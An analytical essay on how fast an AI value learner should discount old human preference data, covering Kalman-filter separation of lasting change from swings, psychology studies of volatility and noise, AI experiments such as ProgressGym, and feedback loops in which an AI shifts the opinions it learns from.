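| 100 million | Almost 0 | 24 days |

If a product became a hundred times more popular, its memory would shrink from most of a decade to less than a season, even if nobody changed a setting.

Surges in feedback cause a related problem, because a controversy may bring in extra comparisons on the subject where opinion is swinging. Suppose feedback triples during the year of a 15-point swing. If the forgetting rate is fixed per comparison, the learner absorbs 4.1 points of the swing instead of 1.5. Discounting by date, as Son and colleagues do, only partly solves this. Old comparisons then lose weight at a steady yearly rate, but the busy year still contributes three times as many comparisons, so the learner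 absorbs 3.75 points. Their theory rules out large surges by assuming that the amount of data in each time step stays between fixed limits. A developer can get back to 1.5 points by averaging each year's comparisons and updating once with the average.

New systems also lack old data. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* divides the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 however short the record is. With λ = 0.9 and only three years of feedback, the newest year gets 37% of the weight, instead of the 10% it would get with a long record. A 15-point swing in that year moves the estimate by 5.5 points. Choosing a higher λ cannot create a ten-year memory from three years of data, so a designer may need to add older surveys.

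Large amounts of feedback also weaken the statistical case for a long memory. If all million comparisons were yes-or-no judgements on a single question, each would have a variance of at most 2,500 squared points, and the trend would be 1.7 millionths of a point per comparison. The approximation for slow trends then gives a best memory of about 60,000 comparisons, or three weeks. With so much data, sampling error almost disappears, and a learner that aims only at accuracy would follow every scare closely. In practice, the comparisons would cover many questions, and a question that received 100 a year would have a best memory of about 1.3 years.

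Some errors don't shrink as the number of comparisons grows. If a developer hires a new group of raters or rewrites their instructions, thousands of judgements may shift together. Such errors justify a longer memory only if they are temporary.

### One rate for many questions

A single λ for every moral question is a compromise, because attitudes on different questions change at different speeds. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* proves that one shared constant rate is always less accurate than separate ones when b²/R differs between the quantities a learner tracks.

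Two questions that Gallup asks every year both have R = 4, but opinion moves by 1.7 points a year on one and by 0.1 on the other. Their best values of λ are 0.29 and 0.81. If the learner must use the same λ for both, the best choice is 0.37. The average squared error then rises only from 2.7 to 2.8 on the fast question, but it triples on the slow one, from 0.6 to 1.8. The fast question largely determines the shared rate, because a higher λ would quickly increase its error from lag. A learner tuned on the most changeable subjects would therefore discard useful evidence about stable ones. The proof applies to steady trends and constant rates, so it does not rule out a single rate that adapts over time.

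In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) offer a practical alternative for systems that choose between answers for individual users. A user who stops wanting short answers probably still cares about accuracy, so the method lowers the confidence placed on what it has learned about a feature of answers only when predictions involving that feature become unexpectedly wrong. They tested the method on ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, after simulating changes in some raters' preferences. It scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, than approaches that forget everything at the same rate.

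The method detects when its predictions have gone wrong by keeping a running average of its errors for each user. This average follows the same absorption formula as the yearly learner, but with a factor of 0.3 per interaction. If a user's preferences change and the errors jump to a new level, the average reaches at least 70% of that level after one interaction, so a week-long change of mind can trigger as much forgetting as a lifelong one.

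## Separating lasting change from swings while they happen

A learner with a single forgetting rate responds to the first year of a swing exactly as it responds to the first year of a lasting change. It might do better with separate estimates of the two. A simple model that allows this has three equations:

poll result = lasting level + swing + noise

lasting level = last year's lasting level + drift + new lasting change

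swing = φ × last year's swing + new swing

The lasting level is a random walk with a steady drift. The swing shrinks each year to a fraction φ of its previous size, where φ is between 0 and 1 (a different φ from the one in Kiley and Vaisey's equation). Each poll's noise affects only that poll. Without the swing and the drift, the model is the random walk plus noise that Muth studied.

### How a Kalman filter divides a surprise

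The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, can estimate the lasting level and the swing together. With yearly polls, it works as follows:

1. Forecast the next poll by taking the estimated lasting level, adding the drift, and adding φ times the estimated swing.
2. Subtract the forecast from the actual result. The difference is the surprise.
3. Divide the surprise among the lasting level, the swing and noise, according to how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the forecast.
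4. Recalculate the uncertainty of both estimates, and repeat the next year.

Suppose last year's lasting level is known exactly, no swing is under way, the drift is zero and φ is 0.5. New lasting changes have a variance of 4, new swings have a variance of 12, and noise has a variance of 4, which is about right for a Gallup poll. The total is 20, so the filter attributes 4/20 of any gap between the poll and the forecast to lasting change, 12/20 to a swing and 4/20 to noise. If the next poll comes in 15 points above the forecast, the filter adds 3 points to the lasting level and 9 to the swing, and attributes the other 3 to noise.

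For the following year, it forecasts a result 7.5 points above the old level (3 plus half of 9). If the poll has returned to the old level, the surprise is −7.5 and the estimated lasting level drops to 1 point above the old one. If the poll is still 15 points up, the surprise is +7.5 and the estimate rises to 5. The estimate now moves by 27% of the surprise instead of 20%, because uncertainty about the lasting level carries over in full from year to year, while uncertainty about an old swing fades.

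The table shows how many of the 15 points this filter and the simple learner at λ = 0.8 have each added to their estimates.

| Year | Rise lasts: filter's lasting level | Rise lasts: λ = 0.8 | Rise ends after a year: filter's lasting level | Rise ends after a year: λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

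The filter follows a lasting change almost as quickly and discards a brief swing much sooner. But it can do this only because it assumes swings fade by half each year. If opinion stayed 15 points up for five years and then fell back, the filter would have counted about 10 of those points as lasting by the end of the five years.

### Why slow swings look like lasting changes

The difference between two Gallup polls has a margin of error of about 5.7 points, so an analyst could be confident that a 15-point rise was fading only after it had fallen by about that much. This takes one year if φ is 0.5, three years if it is 0.8, five if it is 0.9 and ten if it is 0.95. These figures assume that nothing else moves opinion in the meantime. With the variance used above, however, lasting changes alone would typically shift opinion by 6.3 points in ten years, which is enough to hide the fading or be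 mistaken for it.

Estimating φ from the series itself is even harder. If opinion consisted only of swings and the polls had no noise, the correlation between one year's change and the next would be −(1 − φ)/2. For lasting changes, it would be zero. At φ = 0.5 the correlation is −0.25, and distinguishing it from zero would take about 60 yearly changes. At φ = 0.95 it is −0.025, which would take about 6,000. Methods that use the whole series are more efficient, but no method can reveal much about decade-long swings from a record containing only one or two of them. Polling every month doesn't solve this, because it adds readings but no more swings. A designer would therefore have to estimate φ from older questions and assume that opinion on the new one behaves similarly.

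### How people tell change from noise

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem, with change and noise but no fading swings. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens and colleagues (2007) had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but that colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

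People gave more weight to the latest outcome in the volatile phase, which is equivalent to a lower λ. Their learning rates (1 − λ) were close to those of an ideal Bayesian learner, a program that estimates from the outcomes how quickly the odds are changing. The Bayesian learner predicted people's choices better than models with a fixed learning rate for each person, even though the researchers had fitted those models to the data.

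Even the ideal learner needed time to recognise a change. After the chance of blue dropped from 75% to 20%, it spent about 15 trials undecided between a real drop and a run of bad luck. After another 25 trials, it had concluded that the drop was real. It then also expected further changes, so it would have reacted faster to the next one.

Volatility may affect people's learning rates less reliably than the original result suggests. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* estimated a learning rate for every trial and found no significant difference between stable and volatile phases. It suggests that the unequal phase lengths in the original design may partly explain the discrepancy.

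Behrens and colleagues varied how often the odds changed, but not how noisy the outcomes were. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, argue that a learner has to estimate both. Change and noise both make outcomes harder to predict, but a learner should learn faster when there is more change and more slowly when there is more noise. It can tell them apart by the correlation between successive outcomes, which rises with change and falls with noise. Many earlier models, including the filter in Piray and Daw's *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (2020), took the amount of noise as known.

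Piray and Daw disabled the part of their model that estimates noise. As outcomes became noisier, the model then attributed the extra surprises to change and learned faster, when it should have learned more slowly. When they instead disabled the part that estimates change, the model learned more slowly as change increased.

People sometimes mistake noise for change, and change for noise. In a preprint, *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) had 2,532 people catch coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements were the change, and the wind that blew the coins about was the noise. On average, people correctly learned faster when the bird moved more and more slowly when the wind was stronger. But 349 people learned faster when the wind was stronger, and 315 learned more slowly when the bird moved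 more. Another 526 responded clearly and correctly to both, and the rest fitted none of these groups. The instructions had told everyone that there were two separate sources of uncertainty, information a value learner would lack unless its designer built it in.

A value learner that forgets faster whenever its predictions fail can mistake noise for change. If a developer hires less careful raters, predictions will fail more often, and the learner will discard old judgements just when it needs more of them to average out the noise. The method that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested, which forgets in response to unexpected errors, would need some safeguard against this. Estimating noise separately, as Piray and Daw do, would help. But their method relies on the correlation between successive polls, which rises during a slow swing as it does during a lasting change, so it cannot distinguish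 the two.

### What AI researchers have tried

Son and colleagues applied their discount to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. In one experiment, they took Americans' real answers to questions about global issues and shifted them gradually, over 100 time steps, toward the answers given in Germany, Japan or Brazil. With γ = 0.95, the trained model favoured the currently preferred answer in more than 60% of test pairs. Methods that ignore time did so in around 55%, and putting the date in the prompt barely helped.

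In the experiments with a sudden switch between reward models, the advantage reached 20 points when most preferences flipped and the switch came late in the data. A simpler method, which drops everything older than a fixed window, did about as well in a small synthetic test but took longer to train.

The country experiment drew on real answers, but it simulated drift by using differences between countries in place of change over time. Its steps have no length in years, so γ = 0.95 cannot be converted into a yearly rate.

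For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 38 gigabytes of real historical text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models on each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of the time. Another model then learns from these stand-ins, one century per step. In the first of three challenges, it has to follow their values as they change. In the second, it has to predict later values. In the third, its own output also influences the stand-ins. The researchers measure values with a questionnaire covering 19 dimensions, such as how a model chooses between moral rules in a dilemma.

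They compared methods that train on the latest century's preferences with methods that extrapolate past changes into the future. The results depended on the training technique. With direct preference optimisation, training on the latest century scored slightly higher than extrapolating, both at following values (7.03 against 6.95) and at anticipating them (31.7 against 31.3). With reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique that uses a reward model, the more elaborate of two extrapolation methods scored much higher than training on the latest century, both at following values (6.75 against 4.28) and at anticipating them (29.5 against 23.3).

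Some of the comparisons also bear on forgetting, because one version of the method continues training the previous century's model and another starts afresh each time. With direct preference optimisation, continuing was slightly better on both challenges. With reinforcement learning, starting afresh was better for following values but worse for anticipating them. Qiu and colleagues call all these results "merely exploratory", and say that the historical models had limited ability to reflect the trends of their times. A step of a century is also far too long to help set a yearly forgetting rate, since the whole rise in approval of interracial marriage since 1958 would fit inside one step.

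Later research has collected repeated judgements from the same people, though over a much shorter period. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, least often when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient.

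The data also showed signs of change beyond this inconsistency. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The 153 people who were least stable on both measures were also the hardest to predict. An AI model's error rate was 5 to 16 points higher for them than for the most stable group, depending on the type of model. In three of four tests, their error rate also rose as the training data aged.

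The choices did not show why people had changed. Many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask for reasons as well as choices. They also note that giving recent judgements more weight, as Son and colleagues do, suits a genuine change of mind, whereas random inconsistency requires methods that are robust to noise.

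Their design suggests a way to measure noise. Someone who gives different answers to the same question within half an hour has probably not changed their values, so the rate of such reversals estimates noise. If answers differ more often between sessions than within them, the excess estimates change. A developer could easily add repeated questions to ordinary feedback, but comparing answers given two weeks or even two years apart would not show whether the change lasts.

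Two other recent papers also do not use surveys repeated over the years to set a forgetting rate. *SocioBench* (2025) tests language models against real answers from an international social survey, but says its data are static and cannot track longer-term drift. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls continual learning of changing norms "underexplored", in contrast to the extensive work on updating facts.

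A well-chosen forgetting rate may also have less effect than a designer expects. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances language models express on subjects such as abortion through successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on example conversations established the stances, and later preference optimisation on two popular datasets hardly changed them. Datasets with more moral disagreement might have had a larger effect. But if the result holds generally, a developer who discounts old preference comparisons and leaves old example conversations in place would apply the forgetting rate to the stage that has less influence on the model's stances.

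### Replaying the past

A designer could test forgetting rates by running a learner through the historical record as if each year were the present:

1. Choose the questions by a fixed rule, such as every moral question the General Social Survey (GSS) asked in at least five rounds, including those it later dropped. This avoids a sample made up of famous changes.
2. Put whole topics, not single questions, into two groups. Trends reversed on all six abortion questions in Smith's 1989 data, so with some of them in each group the test would partly be scoring the learner on what it had already seen.
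3. For each year, give the learner only the figures available at the time.
4. Compare its estimate with opinion ten years later, averaged over several polls to reduce sampling error.
5. Choose the λ with the smallest error on the first group of topics, and then score it once on the second.

The third step is easy to get wrong. For example, Charlesworth and Banaji's adjusted Project Implicit series matches each year's visitors to the average mix of visitors over the whole period, so even its earliest values depend partly on who visited later. A fair replay would have to redo the adjustment for every year.

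The test needs many topics because the best memory length can differ between them, as two cases from earlier sections show. In 1966, Gallup's latest poll on the death penalty (42% in favour) was 24 points below the 1976 figure. The average of the five polls since 1956 was 48%, so a longer memory would have predicted the 1976 figure better. In 2016, the latest poll on same-sex marriage (61%) was only 4 points below the 2026 figure, and giving any weight to older polls would have made the error larger.

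The three-part filter's score should also be compared with those of simpler methods, such as using only the newest poll or extending the recent trend. If the filter cannot beat them on new topics, its extra parameters are not worth having. Strimling and colleagues came close to such a test when they forecast 2018 opinion from data up to 2010, but they did not compare forgetting rates.

Even a large replay would provide less evidence than one might expect from the number of questions. If a learner needs ten years of data before its first estimate, a GSS question that runs from 1972 to 2024 provides only four ten-year outcomes that don't overlap. Twenty topics would provide 80, but these would not be independent, because events in any one decade can affect many topics. The designer should therefore hold back some years as well as some topics, for example by choosing λ on data up to 2000 and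 scoring it on later data.

### Whether past speeds will hold

A forgetting rate that would have worked since 1972 could fail if lasting changes become faster or swings become longer. The fastest sustained changes in the five long-running poll series show little sign of acceleration. The two that began after 2005 averaged 2.7 points a year, compared with 2.5 for the earlier three. But these are only five well-known cases, and the typical speed could easily have changed moderately without showing up in them.

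The Project Implicit forecasts of bias mostly erred in one direction before 2020 and in the other afterwards. Within each period, the errors tended to go the same way across topics, so testing the forecasts on other topics from the same years would not have revealed the problem.

A learner can re-estimate its forgetting rate as new data arrive. The ideal learner in Behrens and colleagues' task also estimated how much the speed of change might vary, but it had hundreds of outcomes to learn from. A learner with yearly polls would need many years to establish that swings had become longer, and until then it would treat the longer swings as lasting changes.

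### When the AI changes the opinions it learns from

All the methods so far assume that opinion moves independently of the learner. A widely used AI system could break this assumption, because people who talk to it may move toward the views it expresses. Suppose opinion jumps by h points. Each year afterwards, people move a share s of the way toward the AI's estimate, while the AI moves a share 1 − λ of the way toward them. They eventually meet at

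final change in opinion = h × (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + s)

Suppose opinion jumps 15 points, the jump would have been permanent without the AI, and s is 0.05 (an invented figure). Opinion ends 13.6 points up with λ = 0.5 but only 10 points up with λ = 0.9, a loss of a third of the change. The AI's estimate then matches the polls exactly, so an accuracy test would not detect the loss. A long memory seems cautious when the AI only observes opinion, but it holds opinion back when the AI also influences it.

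Some evidence supports such an influence, but none of it measures s. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views. *ProgressGym* simulates the loop in its third challenge by training the stand-ins for humans on the AI's output. The best method scored 39.0, against 36.5 for the worst that completed the test, so the choice of method seems to matter somewhat. However, the score rewards moving the stand-ins closer to the values of later centuries, which is progress only if those values were better.

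*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies how beliefs can become entrenched when people learn from AI systems that learned from people. In its mathematical model, this happens when there is a feedback loop and people trust the AI too much. In its simulations, opinions become less diverse before they are fully entrenched, so falling diversity could be an early warning. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which the paper describes as partial support for the hypothesis. But a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, and the range of concepts in a conversation is only loosely related to anyone's moral views.

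A developer could test for the effect directly by releasing a new version of the system to randomly chosen users first, then asking them and the other users the same moral questions over several years. Comparing users with people who avoid AI would be easier but less reliable, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Either comparison would also miss views that spread from users to the people around them. Surveys from before chatbots became widely used are free of this influence, but as they age, a forgetting rate based on them depends more on the assumption that attitudes still change as fast as they did then.
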